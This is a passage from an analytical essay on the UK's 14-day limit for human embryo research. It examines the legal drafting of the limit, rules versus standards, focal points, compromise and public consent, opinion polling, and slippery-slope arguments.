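People who could be prosecuted need a clear rule because breaking it is a serious crime. Warnock's *The Regulation of Technology* (1998) gives the maximum penalty as ten years in prison. It would be unfair to threaten a scientist with that for misjudging a gradual change in a few cells. In the Progress Educational Trust's *Should we extend the 14-day period for cultivating human embryos*, a lawyer whose client asks about going past day 14 can simply answer "No". If the limit were a stage of development instead, the lawyer would have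 to ask which embryo the client meant and who had examined it.

A limit counted in days is easier to inspect than one based on the primitive streak, because an inspector can check dates without having seen the embryo. To check for the streak, an inspector would have to be present at the right time or rely on the laboratory's photographs and judgement. The Department of Health & Social Security recommended that applicants for a research licence state how many days they would keep the embryos, how they would dispose of them afterwards, and what records they would keep. Inspectors would have access to the records, and one named person would be responsible for each project.

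The third reason was to keep experts from arguing about every prosecution. Julian Hitchcock, a lawyer who contributed to the Nuffield collection, agrees that counting days frees courts from detailed questions of embryology. For the same reason, he says, a 19-day limit would be more practical than a law that referred to the neural tube. But he thinks the 14-day limit is tied to an event with little ethical significance, and that the certainty of counting days does not make up for this.

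Hitchcock's criticism limits what the argument can establish. Everyone can also count to 10 or 20, so ease of counting is a reason to use a number of days rather than a developmental stage, but not a reason to choose 14. A limit can also be easy to enforce without relating to anything important.

Warnock later thought this simplicity had made the rule a success. In BioNews' *Baroness Mary Warnock interview on the 14-day rule*, she said the committee's proposals got through Parliament only because they included a definite number of days, and that a stage of development "would not have worked". She was well placed to judge what Parliament would accept, but there is much less evidence about enforcement, because no laboratory could get near the limit until 2016, and a limit based on the primitive streak would have been just as easy to obey.

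### What the 1990 Act says

Parliament adopted a slightly different rule from the one Warnock described. Section 3(3) of the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* bars the regulator from licensing anyone to keep or use an embryo "after the appearance of the primitive streak". The 14-day limit comes from the next subsection, under which the streak "is to be taken to have appeared" by the end of the 14 days beginning with the day the egg and sperm are mixed, not counting any time in storage.

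Lawyers call this a deeming provision, which requires courts to treat something as true whether or not it is. The law treats the streak as having appeared by the end of day 14, so a scientist who keeps an embryo for 16 days can't use the defence that worried Warnock, which was to prove that the embryo developed slowly and had no streak.

But the words "not later than" allow for the streak to appear sooner. If an embryo has a streak on day 13, the scientist must stop on day 13. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses the research, describes the limit as 14 days or the appearance of the streak, whichever is earlier. In 2008, Parliament amended the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* to state explicitly that the earlier of the two is the limit for embryos that mix human and animal material.

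So the Act still leaves room for a dispute between experts. A prosecutor could say that a streak had appeared on day 13, the accused could deny it, and a court would have to decide what the cells looked like. This could happen only in the last few days before the 14-day limit, and a laboratory could avoid the risk by stopping on day 12. Still, the rule's common name is slightly misleading. Jonathan Montgomery, a professor of health care law who introduced the Nuffield collection, says that strictly it should be called the primitive streak rule.

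A numerical limit is precise only if the law also specifies when to start counting. The Act counts the day of mixing as day 1. If a laboratory mixes eggs and sperm at six in the evening on 1 March, the period runs to the end of 14 March, when the embryo is 13 days and six hours old. The Warnock committee had recommended allowing research until the end of the fourteenth day *after* fertilisation, which would be 15 March. Warnock's 1998 article gives a third starting point, the completion of fertilisation.

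The 14 days were originally counted from the mixing of eggs and sperm. That starting point had to change after scientists found ways of creating embryos without mixing them, such as replacing the nucleus of an egg with one from another cell. Since 2009 the period has begun with the day on which "the process of creating the embryo began".

Hitchcock imagines a harder case, in which scientists assemble 16 to 20 human stem cells into something that resembles a normal embryo on day four. The clock starts when they begin, so he argues that the Act should in theory let them continue to the equivalent of day 18. But he points out in a note that a streak that appeared on day 8 would bring the limit forward automatically. An embryo that started at the equivalent of day four would presumably form its streak ten or eleven days into the count, and the scientists would have to stop then. The reference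 to the streak is useful here because the number of days is no longer a good proxy for development.

### Rules, standards and their errors

Legal theorists distinguish between rules and standards, and Louis Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992) explains the difference by when the law's requirements are decided. Under a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, lawmakers decide before anyone acts, whereas under a standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, a court decides much of it afterward. Rules therefore tend to take more work to write, because lawmakers must do the research in advance. Standards tend to take more work to use, because drivers have to guess what a court would say and the court has to work it out each time.

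Kaplow argues that rules suit things people do often, because the effort of writing a rule is spread over many cases. Few laboratories do embryo research, so this argument supports the 14-day rule less than it supports speed limits. The long prison sentence for breaking the limit and the difficulty of the biology are better reasons for a rule here. A limit at the appearance of the primitive streak would also be a rule in Kaplow's sense, because lawmakers would have chosen the test in advance, but applying it would take some of the judgement that a standard requires.

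British law combines case-by-case judgment with a fixed limit. Before day 14, the HFEA applies something like a standard, deciding whether each project is justified for one of the purposes Parliament allows. After day 14 it has no such discretion, however valuable the research. Montgomery describes the limit as separating ethical questions that the law treats as closed from those it leaves open. The law therefore satisfies people who would rather judge every experiment on its merits, but only for younger embryos.

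Rules produce mistakes that a wise judge with plenty of time could avoid. Frederick Schauer's *Playing by the Rules* (1991) explains that a rule relies on a generalisation that is usually true, but applies even in cases where the generalisation is false. One of Schauer's examples is a restaurant that bans dogs because they tend to annoy the customers. The ban is over-inclusive because it covers cases outside its purpose, such as quiet dogs that would bother nobody. It is also under-inclusive because it misses cases within its purpose, such as noisy people who are much more annoying than most dogs. The owner could avoid both errors by judging each visitor, but would then have to argue with visitors at the door.

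### An invented example

The following example, with invented figures, shows how these errors trade off. A laboratory has 100 embryos. The streak appears at the start of day 13 in 10 of them, day 14 in 30, day 15 in 40 and day 16 in 20. Suppose the law is meant to allow research until the streak appears and stop it then, and the scientists keep every embryo for as long as the law allows.

A limit at the end of day 14 is right for the 40 embryos whose streaks appear on day 15. It is too lenient for the 40 whose streaks appear on day 13 or 14, which the scientists keep for one or two days too long. It is too strict for the 20 whose streaks appear on day 16, which the scientists could have studied for another day. So the limit is wrong for 60 of the 100 embryos. The size of the errors also matters, and the table measures it in embryo-days (one embryo for one day).

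| Limit | Embryo-days kept too long | Embryo-days of research lost | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of day 12 | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| End of day 13 | 10 | 80 | 90 |
| End of day 14 | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| End of day 15 | 130 | 0 | 130 |
| Appearance of the streak | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Streak or end of day 14, whichever comes first | 0 | 20 | 20 |

If both kinds of error are equally bad, day 14 does best on these figures among limits that use only a number. Many people would think it worse to keep an embryo too long than to lose a day of research. If it is twice as bad, day 13 does better than day 14 (100 against 120). If it is ten times as bad, day 12 does best. So even someone who knew exactly when every streak would appear would have to make a moral judgement about the two errors before choosing the number.

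The last two rows assume that scientists can always tell when a streak has appeared. Suppose instead that, under the streak-based limit, they misjudge this by one day for 20 of the embryos. The total error is then 20 embryo-days, still much less than the 70 for the 14-day limit. If errors were all that mattered, the law should set the limit by developmental stage.

But the law also has to settle disputes. Suppose inspectors challenge the scientists' judgement about 25 embryos under the streak-based limit, and nobody disputes the dates under the 14-day limit. The streak-based limit avoids 50 embryo-days of error, so it is worth having only if the average dispute does less harm than two embryo-days of error. Disputes would probably be much rarer in practice, but a single criminal trial could do far more harm than all the errors in the table. Scientists who feared a trial would probably also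 stop early, and so lose some of the research time that the streak-based limit was supposed to give them.

The 1990 Act's combination of the two limits does quite well here. Experts could dispute only the 40 embryos whose streaks appear by day 14, since the 14-day limit settles the rest. The Act also keeps most of the accuracy of the streak-based limit, if somebody looks for early streaks. If inspectors check only the dates, it works like a plain 14-day limit, and 40 embryos stay in the laboratory too long.

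### Why some numbers are easier to agree on

Neither vagueness nor enforcement explains why the committee chose 14. The economist Thomas Schelling suggested a different kind of reason in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people to imagine that they had to meet somebody in New York City, but neither knew where or when and they couldn't communicate. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. Noon is no better a time to meet than ten past eleven, but each person could expect the other to think of it. Schelling called such choices focal points.

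Schelling thought that focal points also matter when people can talk but want different things. Someone who gives way in a negotiation needs an obvious place to stop, or the other side will expect further concessions. He applied this to limits in war. Two enemies can both avoid using poison gas without discussing it, but they would find it very hard to keep to a limit above zero, because neither could guess how much gas the other thought was allowed.

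Fourteen days has several features of a focal point. It is exactly two weeks, it suited people who cared about either implantation or the streak, and the American board and the British Medical Association had already proposed it. A 13-day limit would have been just as easy to enforce, but someone would have had to justify departing from 14. The order of events also fits, since Franklin dates the committee's choice of the streak as the basis for its rule to 9 November 1983, about a month before the members settled on 14 days. The embryology gave them a rough period, and 14 was the number within it that people had already heard of.

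More recent proposals also tend to use whole weeks. Several contributors to the Nuffield collection discuss limits of 21 or 28 days, although Warnock thought an extra two or three days would be valuable. A 28-day limit would also close most of the gap in scientists' knowledge, because at around 28 days they can begin to learn from embryos lost in miscarriages. As with 14 days, different people could accept this limit for different reasons.

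Unlike the other arguments in this section, a focal point can justify an exact number, but only to people who already accept a limit near that number. Someone who thinks all embryo research is wrong has no reason to care that 14 is a convenient number of days. Countries that did accept a limit could adopt 14 days without thinking it was better than 13. A focal point also becomes stronger as people use it. Once a dozen countries had adopted 14 days, the next could choose it simply because the others had, and a scientist who worked in two of them could follow one rule.

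## Compromise and public acceptability

The strongest opponents of embryo research never accepted the 14-day limit, although people often describe it as a compromise between the two sides. This leaves open what kind of agreement it was and who took part in it.

In a compromise, each side accepts less than it wants because the other side does the same, and each still thinks its own position was better. In a consensus, everyone thinks the outcome is right. Two well-known theories describe how people can also agree on a rule for different reasons.

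In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls asked how a society can be stable when its citizens hold incompatible religious and moral views. He proposed an overlapping consensus, in which citizens accept the same basic principles of justice, each on moral grounds drawn from their own outlook. Rawls contrasted this with a truce like the one between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century, who tolerated each other only while neither side could win. In an overlapping consensus, people keep to the shared principles even when their own group becomes strong enough to ignore them.

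In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that people who can't agree on a theory can often agree on what to do. Members of the United States Sentencing Commission, for example, disagreed about whether the purpose of punishment was to deter crime or to give offenders what they deserve, so they based their guidelines largely on the average sentences judges had given in the past.

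The Warnock committee came closest to a consensus on the need for a law. Warnock recalled in 1985 that nearly everyone wanted one. The public wanted to be sure that no "nameless horrors" were happening in laboratories. Scientists wanted protection from private prosecutions and from people who might disrupt their work, and many wanted someone else to share the burden of deciding what was morally acceptable. This is a good example of what Sunstein had in mind, but the agreement was only to have a law, which could have set almost any numerical limit.

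Fewer people agreed on 14 days as the limit. Those who wanted research to stop at the end of implantation could accept it, and so could those who cared about the primitive streak. Because their reasons differed, this was also an incompletely theorised agreement, but only among people who already accepted some embryo research.

Support for the 14-day rule looks more like a truce than an overlapping consensus. Rawls was writing about the basic principles of a society, so one rule about embryos is a limited test of his theory. But when opponents of embryo research had a large majority in the House of Commons in 1985, they voted for a ban. Scientists' support seems to have lasted while the rule barely restricted their work, since some of them called for a longer limit soon after scientists first managed to grow embryos for nearly 14 days, in 2016.

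### What opponents of research gained

Warnock wrote of research itself that "there could be no halfway opinion here". Nobody on the committee wanted unregulated research, so the members had to choose between controlled research and none. On this account, the majority recommended what they thought right and outvoted the minority, rather than compromising with it.

Fourteen days is a middle position on how long scientists may keep an embryo, but the three committee members who opposed all research objected to destroying embryos at all. On their view, destroying an embryo on day 13 is as bad as destroying it on day 30. The committee also recommended that nobody transfer a research embryo to a woman, so every embryo used in research dies whatever the limit is. At most, a short limit reduces the number of deaths indirectly, by preventing some experiments that need older embryos.

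Opponents gained something from the law as a whole. Warnock pointed out that embryos then had no legal rights, and that an elaborate system controlled research on live animals while nothing similar covered human embryos. Under the committee's proposals, scientists would need a licence for each project and would have to show that the work was scientifically valid and could not be done without human embryos. The licensing body would include lay people with no financial interest in the research. Opponents would have gained all of this under a limit of 10 or 20 days too. The time limit itself added a public acknowledgement that human embryos are not ordinary laboratory material, and a fixed limit to defend if scientists later asked for a longer one.

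For opponents, this bargain was better than having no law, but much worse than the ban that the Commons had supported in 1985.

The limit offered more to people who were uneasy about the research but did not think of a newly fertilised egg as a person. Many of them worried that scientists would experiment on embryos that looked more and more like babies, and a time limit addressed that worry directly. If the 14-day rule was a compromise, it was mainly between scientists and this middle group.

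### Compromise as a moral reason

Some philosophers think compromise is more than a way of getting a law passed. Cavaliere, in *A 14-day limit for bioethics* (2017), argues that the 14-day limit is valuable because it is a compromise. She starts from value pluralism, the fact that people in the same society hold conflicting values, and thinks that lawmakers should respect this conflict when they cannot resolve it. One of her arguments is about trust:

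1. Scientific research improves people's lives, so it should continue.
2. It cannot continue without public trust.
3. So there is good reason to preserve public trust in research.

If most people strongly oppose a longer limit, this argument gives lawmakers a reason not to adopt one. If people are divided, it gives them a reason to look for a rule that does not simply override one side.

Cavaliere thinks the argument is sound but is uneasy about it, because trust matters in it only as a means of keeping research going. Officials who think this way may assume that objectors are badly informed, when the objectors understand the science but have different values. She therefore adds an argument from respect. In a democracy, people with conflicting views should have an equal say on matters of common concern and should justify their views to one another. This means that supporters of research should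 give some weight to views they don't share.

She also thinks supporters misjudge the harms. They count the benefits of research to society, but they consider possible harm only to the embryo, which they think cannot be harmed. They leave out the effect on people who believe embryos deserve protection. These people may come to feel that their own society does not value them.

The argument from trust gives a fairly good reason to have a limit and to be careful about changing it. Embryo research depends on public money and on patients who donate embryos, so scientists would suffer if they lost the public's trust. But the argument does little to support 14 days in particular, since people could have trusted a 12-day limit just as much.

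Equal respect does not by itself require compromise, since an ordinary vote gives everyone an equal say and could still produce a total ban or no limit at all. Cavaliere's argument from respect also needs the premise that the losing side should get part of what it wanted. That premise seems reasonable when the issue matters deeply to the losers and they are likely to keep losing. But the 14-day limit gave the strongest opponents very little of what they wanted. A ban on creating embryos for research, which four other members of the committee favoured, would have given them more. So someone who accepts Cavaliere's argument might conclude that the committee should have compromised more, and on something other than the number of days.

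Cavaliere also describes the committee's approach as a form of moral relativism, the view that moral judgements are true only relative to a society. This description seems mistaken, because people can respect a view they think is false and design a law with its holders in mind. Warnock said the majority recommended what it thought was right.

### Does splitting the difference make a rule right?

An obvious objection to compromise is that a position isn't correct just because it lies between two others. If one person thinks an embryo deserves full protection and another thinks it deserves none, one of them may be right. The midpoint also depends on where each side starts. Halfway between a ban and a 28-day limit is 14 days, but if scientists had asked for 60 days, it would have been 30. A committee that always chose the midpoint would therefore encourage both sides to exaggerate their demands.

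The Warnock committee did not calculate its limit this way. Defenders of compromise think it helps to decide what the law should be while people go on disagreeing, but few think it shows which view is true. The philosopher Martin Benjamin argued in *Splitting the Difference* (1990) that someone can accept a compromise without betraying their principles, because living peacefully with people who disagree may be one of those principles. An opponent of embryo research could accept the 14-day rule as law on these grounds and still campaign against it.

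Avishai Margalit, however, argued in *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2010) that people should never accept a compromise that sets up or maintains a system of cruelty and humiliation, even for the sake of peace. He discussed the bargain over slavery in the American Constitution. Those who made the bargain each gained something, but enslaved people had no part in it and suffered the consequences.

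Someone who believes that embryos are persons will object that the 14-day rule is a compromise made at the embryo's expense. Replying that both sides gave something up does not answer this objection, because it assumes that the embryo is not a third party whose loss counts. The argument from compromise therefore works best for people who are unsure about the embryo's status, or who think the embryo matters to some degree. Someone certain that embryos are persons may still have a reason to obey the law, but it would have to be that Parliament made the law fairly.

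### Moral experts or a representative committee

Another response to disagreement is to refer the question to people who are better at answering it. Peter Singer argued in *Moral Experts* (1972) that someone who understands moral concepts and arguments, and has time to gather the facts and think about them, will probably reach sound conclusions more often than someone who does not. Singer and Deane Wells applied this to government committees in *The Reproductive Revolution* (1984). Warnock reports their view that ordinary advisory committees, such as the American Ethics Advisory Board, are bound to reach "wishy-washy and ambiguous conclusions". They wanted committees of people who could reason well, understood the main ethical theories and could learn the relevant facts.

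R. M. Hare, who had taught Singer at Oxford, gave a deeper argument for relying on trained reasoning. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), he distinguished the intuitions that guide everyday life from the critical thinking people need when intuitions conflict. Critical thinking means working out how each option would affect everyone concerned and weighing all their preferences equally. On this view, when people's feelings about an issue conflict, a committee cannot settle the dispute by reporting those of its own members.

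A good objection to Warnock's statement that the choice of 14 days was "intuitive" is that a person with the opposite intuition learns nothing from hearing that most of the committee disagreed.

Warnock replied that Singer and Wells's experts sounded like reasonably bright people who had taken a first-year course in moral philosophy. She saw only one reason to call them experts, which was to make everyone else accept their conclusions without question, and nobody would do that on matters of birth, death and the family. She also did not see why people with the same training should agree. They would still have different feelings about the issues, and she thought no one could make ethical decisions without examining those feelings.

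She was right that training does not produce agreement. Hare argued in *Abortion and the Golden Rule* (1975) that a fetus's potential matters, because people who are glad to have been born should give others the same chance. His student Singer shared much of his approach to ethics but rejected the idea that potential gives a fetus or an embryo a claim to life. If two philosophers with such similar theories could disagree about this, a committee of philosophers would have found it hard to agree on a number.

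But Warnock's reply goes too far, because experts can find mistakes in an argument even if they have no authority to decide what everyone should believe. She was a trained philosopher, and by her own account her training helped the members work out which question to ask. More philosophical criticism might have led the committee to explain why it chose 14 days over 12 or 13.

Warnock thought a unanimous committee would have been unrepresentative because the country itself was divided. She hoped to propose a law to which everyone would "be prepared to consent", whatever their private reservations. Yet she admitted that she had no satisfactory answer to people who asked why the government had chosen those particular members. Seven of the sixteen were doctors or scientists, a far higher share than in the population. The committee also met in private, which Cavaliere thinks fell short of a truly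 democratic debate. The case for its legitimacy therefore rests mostly on Parliament's later debate and vote on its proposals.

### Giving reasons in public

Warnock acknowledged that the committee's proposals had to be practical but "could not be too overtly practical or pragmatic", because society also had to find them acceptable. This raises the question of whether advisers may give the public one reason for a number when they chose it for another.

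The committee publicly justified the 14-day limit by pointing to the primitive streak, although some members had privately favoured 14 days because scientists seemed to find it reasonable. The published reason was still genuine, since the members had chosen the streak before they chose the number of days. Cavaliere quotes Anne McLaren, the committee's embryologist, as saying that if she had to name the stage at which she began to be herself, she would choose the appearance of the streak.

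People can honestly give a reason for a decision even if that reason did not decide the matter. A judge may feel sure of a verdict before working out the legal argument for it, and the argument may still be a good one. But advisers deceive people if they give a reason they don't believe, or let people think it supports more than it does. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997), Rawls thought people may argue from beliefs they don't share, to show others that they too can accept a policy, as long as they say openly that they are doing so. A committee that was unsure about the primitive streak could therefore have told those who care about individuality that they had a reason to accept the limit, provided it did not pretend to share their view.

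The Warnock committee explained why research should stop before the primitive streak appears, but left readers to assume that this also explained the choice of exactly 14 days. This failing was less serious than deception. The committee could have added that a nearby number would have done about as well, but members may have feared that Parliament would find this less convincing. Warnock admitted it in 2017 and the rule survived, although by then it had been law for 27 years.

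A lack of candour can also weaken support for a limit later. If people have heard only one reason for the limit, they may think nothing supports it once that reason is attacked. Some defenders of the 14-day limit added to this problem by calling the embryo before day 14 a "pre-embryo", which made a disputed moral judgement sound like a biological fact. Cavaliere notes that the word had ethical and political significance because it marked the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable research.

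### Measuring what the public will accept

British legal thinkers had long disagreed about how much public feeling should count in law. The judge Patrick Devlin had argued that a shared morality holds society together, so the law may enforce it when ordinary people feel disgust and outrage. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that lawmakers should ask whether a practice does harm, and then whether banning it would do more harm. Warnock's committee relied partly on public feeling when it recommended outlawing commercial surrogacy agencies. As evidence of that feeling, Warnock cited a questionnaire in the magazine *Woman*, which apparently found more than 90 per cent of readers against the agencies. The readers who answered had chosen to take part, so they may not have been typical even of the magazine's readership.

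Warnock knew that the committee's own evidence had a similar problem. People with the most certain views tend to be the loudest, so a government can mistake their opinions for those of a more confused and open-minded majority. Researchers have since tried to find out what that majority thinks about embryo research through opinion polls and longer public discussions.

Cavaliere reports the results of a YouGov poll that the BBC commissioned in 2017. The charity Progress Educational Trust, which published *Fertility, Embryo Research and Genome Editing* (2026), commissioned Ipsos to survey people in Britain in 2022 and in four European countries in 2026. In 2023, the Human Developmental Biology Initiative, a research programme, and Sciencewise, a publicly funded body that supports discussion of science, organised a dialogue with 70 people. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Citizens’ Summit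 to explore public views on future of the ‘14-day rule’* (2026) describes a larger exercise that began this year.

| Exercise | Who took part | What they considered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov poll, January 2017 | 1,740 people in the UK | Extending the limit to 28 days | 48% for extending it, 19% for keeping 14 days, 10% for banning embryo research, 23% none of these |
| Ipsos survey, March 2022 | UK adults who supported embryo research or were neutral | Whether 14 days is too long, too short or about right | 56% about right |
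| Public dialogue, 2023 | 70 people, for 15 hours | The 14-day rule, and embryo models made from stem cells | Most supported some extension or modification, with conditions |
| Ipsos survey, February 2026 | 1,460 UK adults who supported embryo research or were neutral, out of 2,217 | Same question as in 2022 | 56% about right, 11% too short, 7% too long, 23% don't know |
| Citizens' Summit, 2026 | More than 100 people in the UK, for 25 hours | Possible futures for the rule | No vote; findings apparently still unpublished in early December |

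The polls seem to conflict. In 2017 almost half of the respondents wanted to double the limit, but five years later most of those who answered thought 14 days was about right. Opinion may have changed, but the questions also differed. YouGov asked about a particular extension, while Ipsos described the existing rule and asked what people thought of it. People without a firm view may approve of whatever limit they have just heard. In the 2026 survey, half of the Italians who answered also said 14 days was about right, although Italy bans embryo research. The Progress Educational Trust sees this as support for the rule, but it could also mean that people assume a number used in several countries must be sensible.

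Answers to another question in the 2026 survey suggest that many people's views are not settled. Ipsos asked the same respondents which reasons, if any, would justify extending the limit to 28 days. In the UK, 47 per cent chose finding new treatments for congenital diseases, and 39 per cent each chose understanding stillbirth and understanding miscarriage. Only 10 per cent said that no reason would justify it, 20 per cent didn't know and 2 per cent preferred not to answer, which leaves about 68 per cent who accepted at least one reason. Since 56 per cent had said that the current limit was about right, at least 24 per cent must have said this and also accepted a reason to extend it. They may be content with 14 days but willing to change it for a good enough purpose, or they may not have thought about the issue before.

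Ipsos asked about the limit only if people supported embryo research or were neutral, so the 56 per cent amounts to about 37 per cent of the whole UK sample. About 7 per cent of the whole sample thought the limit too short, and about 5 per cent thought it too long. Another 21 per cent opposed embryo research and were not asked about the limit. If they would all prefer a shorter limit or a ban, then people who want less research than the law allows outnumber those who want a longer limit by more than three to one. Some opponents might, however, accept 14 days as a second-best option.

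### Longer discussions

Many people know little about embryos, so their answers to a poll may be guesses. The organisers of public dialogues try to avoid this by giving people information and time. According to BBC Science Focus, participants in a 2023 dialogue met scientists, ethicists, policymakers and people with relevant personal experience, such as donating embryos after IVF. The press release *Public support for extending the 14-day rule on human embryo research* (2023) reports that most participants supported some extension or modification, provided that the research respected society's expectations about the embryo and remained strictly regulated. The organisers called the results an initial snapshot.

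A result from 70 people cannot show what proportion of the country would agree. Even a perfectly random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. Participants also depend on the organisers for information, and one of the organisers here was a research programme with an interest in the outcome. This is a good reason for other people to repeat the exercise, though it is not evidence of bias.

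Before the Citizens' Summit, the Nuffield Council, an independent British body that studies the ethics of medicine and biology, arranged separate conversations with people who had relevant experience or whom medical researchers often overlook. By February 2026, 135 people had taken part. Participants in the Summit came from a panel of about 25,000 people that Ipsos recruits at random. They met six times, including four times online, and listened to fictional scenes about the future of embryo research. In one, a Christian father and his daughter disagree about the research.

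The Nuffield Council on Bioethics chose not to end with a vote among the group of about 100 people. The Council's *Reviewing the 14-day rule* explains that the aim was to understand people's views and priorities about keeping, changing or removing the limit. That makes sense for a group this small, since Parliament could infer almost nothing about the country's views from a 55 to 45 vote, but might learn of reasons that lawmakers had not considered.

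The Council first promised the findings for summer 2026 and later for the autumn. In April, members of the independent group that oversees the work asked whether there was evidence of participants changing their minds. They also wanted the report to include the views of people who favoured a lower limit or none (minutes in Nuffield Council on Bioethics, *14-day rule for Human Embryo Research Public Dialogue Oversight Group Meeting 5*, 2026). On 3 December the Council updated its *Public dialogue* web page, where anyone can listen to the fictional scenes, but it does not appear to have published the participants' conclusions.

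Lawmakers can use this kind of evidence to judge whether people would trust a limit and what conditions they would want. It bears directly on Cavaliere's argument from trust, and governments can use it to anticipate wide resistance to a limit of, say, 60 days. It is less useful for deciding what is right. The philosopher John Harris criticised Warnock for giving weight to people's feelings as such, and argued that lawmakers should respect moral feelings only to the extent that acting on them makes the world better. Whether or not Harris is right, a majority can be wrong, and someone who believes an embryo is a person has no reason to change their mind because 56 per cent of a sample thinks 14 days is about right.

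These results also give no reason to choose 14 days over 13 or 15. None of the published questions asked people to compare the three limits, and most of those who called 14 days "about right" would probably have said the same about 13 if that had been the law.

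## Slippery slopes and firm limits

People's trust in a limit depends partly on whether they expect it to last. Many opponents of embryo research thought the 14-day limit would be only the first of several. This was a slippery-slope argument, the claim that allowing one step will lead or commit us to a later, unacceptable one. Supporters of the research offered the fixed number of days as the answer.

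### Two forms of the argument

The logical form is about what people commit themselves to when they accept a step:

1. There is no morally relevant difference between step A and a later step B.
2. B is wrong.
3. So A is wrong too.

Jefferson (2014), in *Slippery Slope Arguments*, cites John Keown's case against euthanasia. Keown argues that a doctor who agrees to a patient's request to die must already judge that the patient would be better off dead, and that the same judgement would justify killing patients who are unable to ask. The obvious reply is that the request also matters, so the two cases differ.

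People who accept premise 1 can also reason in the other direction, from the acceptability of A to the acceptability of B. The majority of the Warnock committee did this. They saw no moral difference between embryos left over from fertility treatment and embryos created for research, since nobody would transfer either kind to a womb, and they allowed research on both (report of the Department of Health & Social Security). The members who opposed all research could have accepted the same premise and rejected research on both.

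In another version of the logical form, A leads to B through many small steps, none of which seems to matter. This is the heap paradox again, and Jefferson reports wide agreement that the argument fails.

The causal form is a prediction about what people will do:

1. Allowing A would make B more likely.
2. B would be very bad.
3. The added risk of B outweighs the benefits of A.
4. So we should not allow A.

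Someone who argues this way can admit that A is harmless in itself and easy to tell apart from B. The relevant risk in premise 3 is only the increase in the chance of B that A causes. If that chance is 30 per cent when Parliament refuses A and 35 per cent when it allows A, then A adds five percentage points. If B would be 20 times as bad as A is good, the added risk cancels the benefit, because 5 per cent of 20 is 1. A critic who blamed A for the whole 35 per cent would overstate its expected harm sevenfold.

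The philosopher Govert den Hartogh asks why, if we can see now that A is acceptable and B is not, we should expect to lose that ability later. The law professor Eugene Volokh answers in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003) that different people may make the later decision, so you may still see the difference but be outvoted. He defines a slippery slope as any situation in which a decision you might like makes it materially more likely that others will bring about one you oppose.

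### Reasonable lines and effective lines

In *Which slopes are slippery?*, the moral philosopher Bernard Williams (1995) distinguished two kinds of slippery-slope argument. People who make a "horrible result" argument object to what lies at the bottom of the slope. Williams's example was the fear that governments would allow experiments on embryos for longer and longer periods, until scientists were experimenting on well-developed ones. People who make an "arbitrary result" argument object that there is a slope at all, because any stopping place on it will be arbitrary.

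Williams also separated reasonable distinctions from effective ones. A distinction is reasonable if there is a decent argument for drawing it, and effective if people can hold to it, given their psychology and their society. Someone defending a line against the logical form has to show that it is reasonable, but to answer the causal form they also have to show that it is effective.

A line can be reasonable without being effective. A law that allowed experiments on embryos of any age, but only for "exceptionally important" research, would rest on a sensible distinction. It would probably not hold for long, because every applicant would think their own project exceptionally important. The 14-day limit is effective because everyone knows where it is, even though there is almost no moral argument for choosing 14 days over 13.

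Opponents of all embryo research can use Williams's distinction too. The Charlotte Lozier Institute, an American anti-abortion research group, says the alternative to the 14-day rule was "a 0-day rule". A complete ban is easy to remember and leaves nothing to negotiate, so it might be the most effective line, even for someone who thinks research on a two-day-old embryo does no harm. The history of embryo law provides some evidence on whether bans last longer than other limits.

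Williams borrowed an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman to show how people can move down a slippery slope without noticing. Han van Meegeren sold forged Vermeers that became steadily worse, yet experts kept accepting them because they compared each new picture with a group of "Vermeers" that included his earlier forgeries. It became obvious how bad the latest ones were only when someone removed all the forgeries from the group and compared them with genuine Vermeers.

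Some experimental evidence supports this. Jefferson describes a study in which the psychologists Adam Corner, Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford asked people whether an area had enough species of wild animals to deserve protected status as a place of outstanding natural beauty. The researchers told those who said no that an area with a similar number of species had received the status, and a significant number changed their answer. The psychologists conceded that moral decisions are different, because participants in this study could compare numbers to measure how similar two areas were. But a limit on the age of embryos is also a number. If Parliament allowed research up to 16 days, 18 might well seem less extreme than it does now.

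A licensing body that compared each new project with the last one it had approved could make the same mistake as the Vermeer experts. A fixed limit prevents this because officials compare every project with the same number. It gives less protection when someone proposes changing the number, since people will then compare the proposal with the limit at the time.

### How one law can lead to another

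LaFollette, in *Living on a Slippery Slope*, complains that slippery-slope arguments easily sway people even when the details are vague or missing. Volokh supplies the details by describing separate mechanisms through which one decision can make another more likely. Several of them work even if nobody's moral views change.

One of his examples is a plan to put police video cameras on street lamps. Suppose 20 per cent of voters oppose any cameras, another 20 per cent want them only if the police soon wipe the tapes and use no face recognition, and the other 60 per cent would like the police to keep the tapes and use face recognition. In this example, 30 per cent of each of the last two groups also think cameras cost too much, and a proposal needs 55 per cent to pass.

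A proposal for full surveillance would get 42 per cent of the vote (70 per cent of 60) and fail. A proposal for limited cameras would pass with 56 per cent, made up of those votes and another 14 per cent from moderates, who want only limited cameras. But once the government had paid for the cameras, cost would no longer be an objection, and a proposal to add face recognition and keep the tapes would pass with 60 per cent, which is the outcome the moderates most wanted to avoid.

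Volokh calls this a cost-lowering slope. A related mechanism begins with the need to enforce a law. Suppose half of voters would support a strict ban on marijuana, which is not enough to pass it, but 60 per cent would support a lightly enforced ban. Once the lightly enforced ban is in place, some people who voted against it may decide that a law everyone ignores is worse than a strictly enforced one. In Volokh's example, they make up 20 per cent of voters, enough to give strict enforcement a majority.

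In other cases the first decision changes what people think or who has power. Volokh's *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes* says that people often infer from a law's existence that the reasons for it are sound, and then accept other proposals that rest on the same reasons. His *Types of Political Power Slippery Slopes* gives the example of letting immigrants vote before they become citizens. If they tend to favour more immigration, the country may then admit more immigrants. His *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes* points out that people may also abandon a middle position because it is too much trouble to apply. The United States Supreme Court once came within one vote of ending the rule that the Constitution does not protect obscene material, partly because judges found the test for obscenity so difficult.

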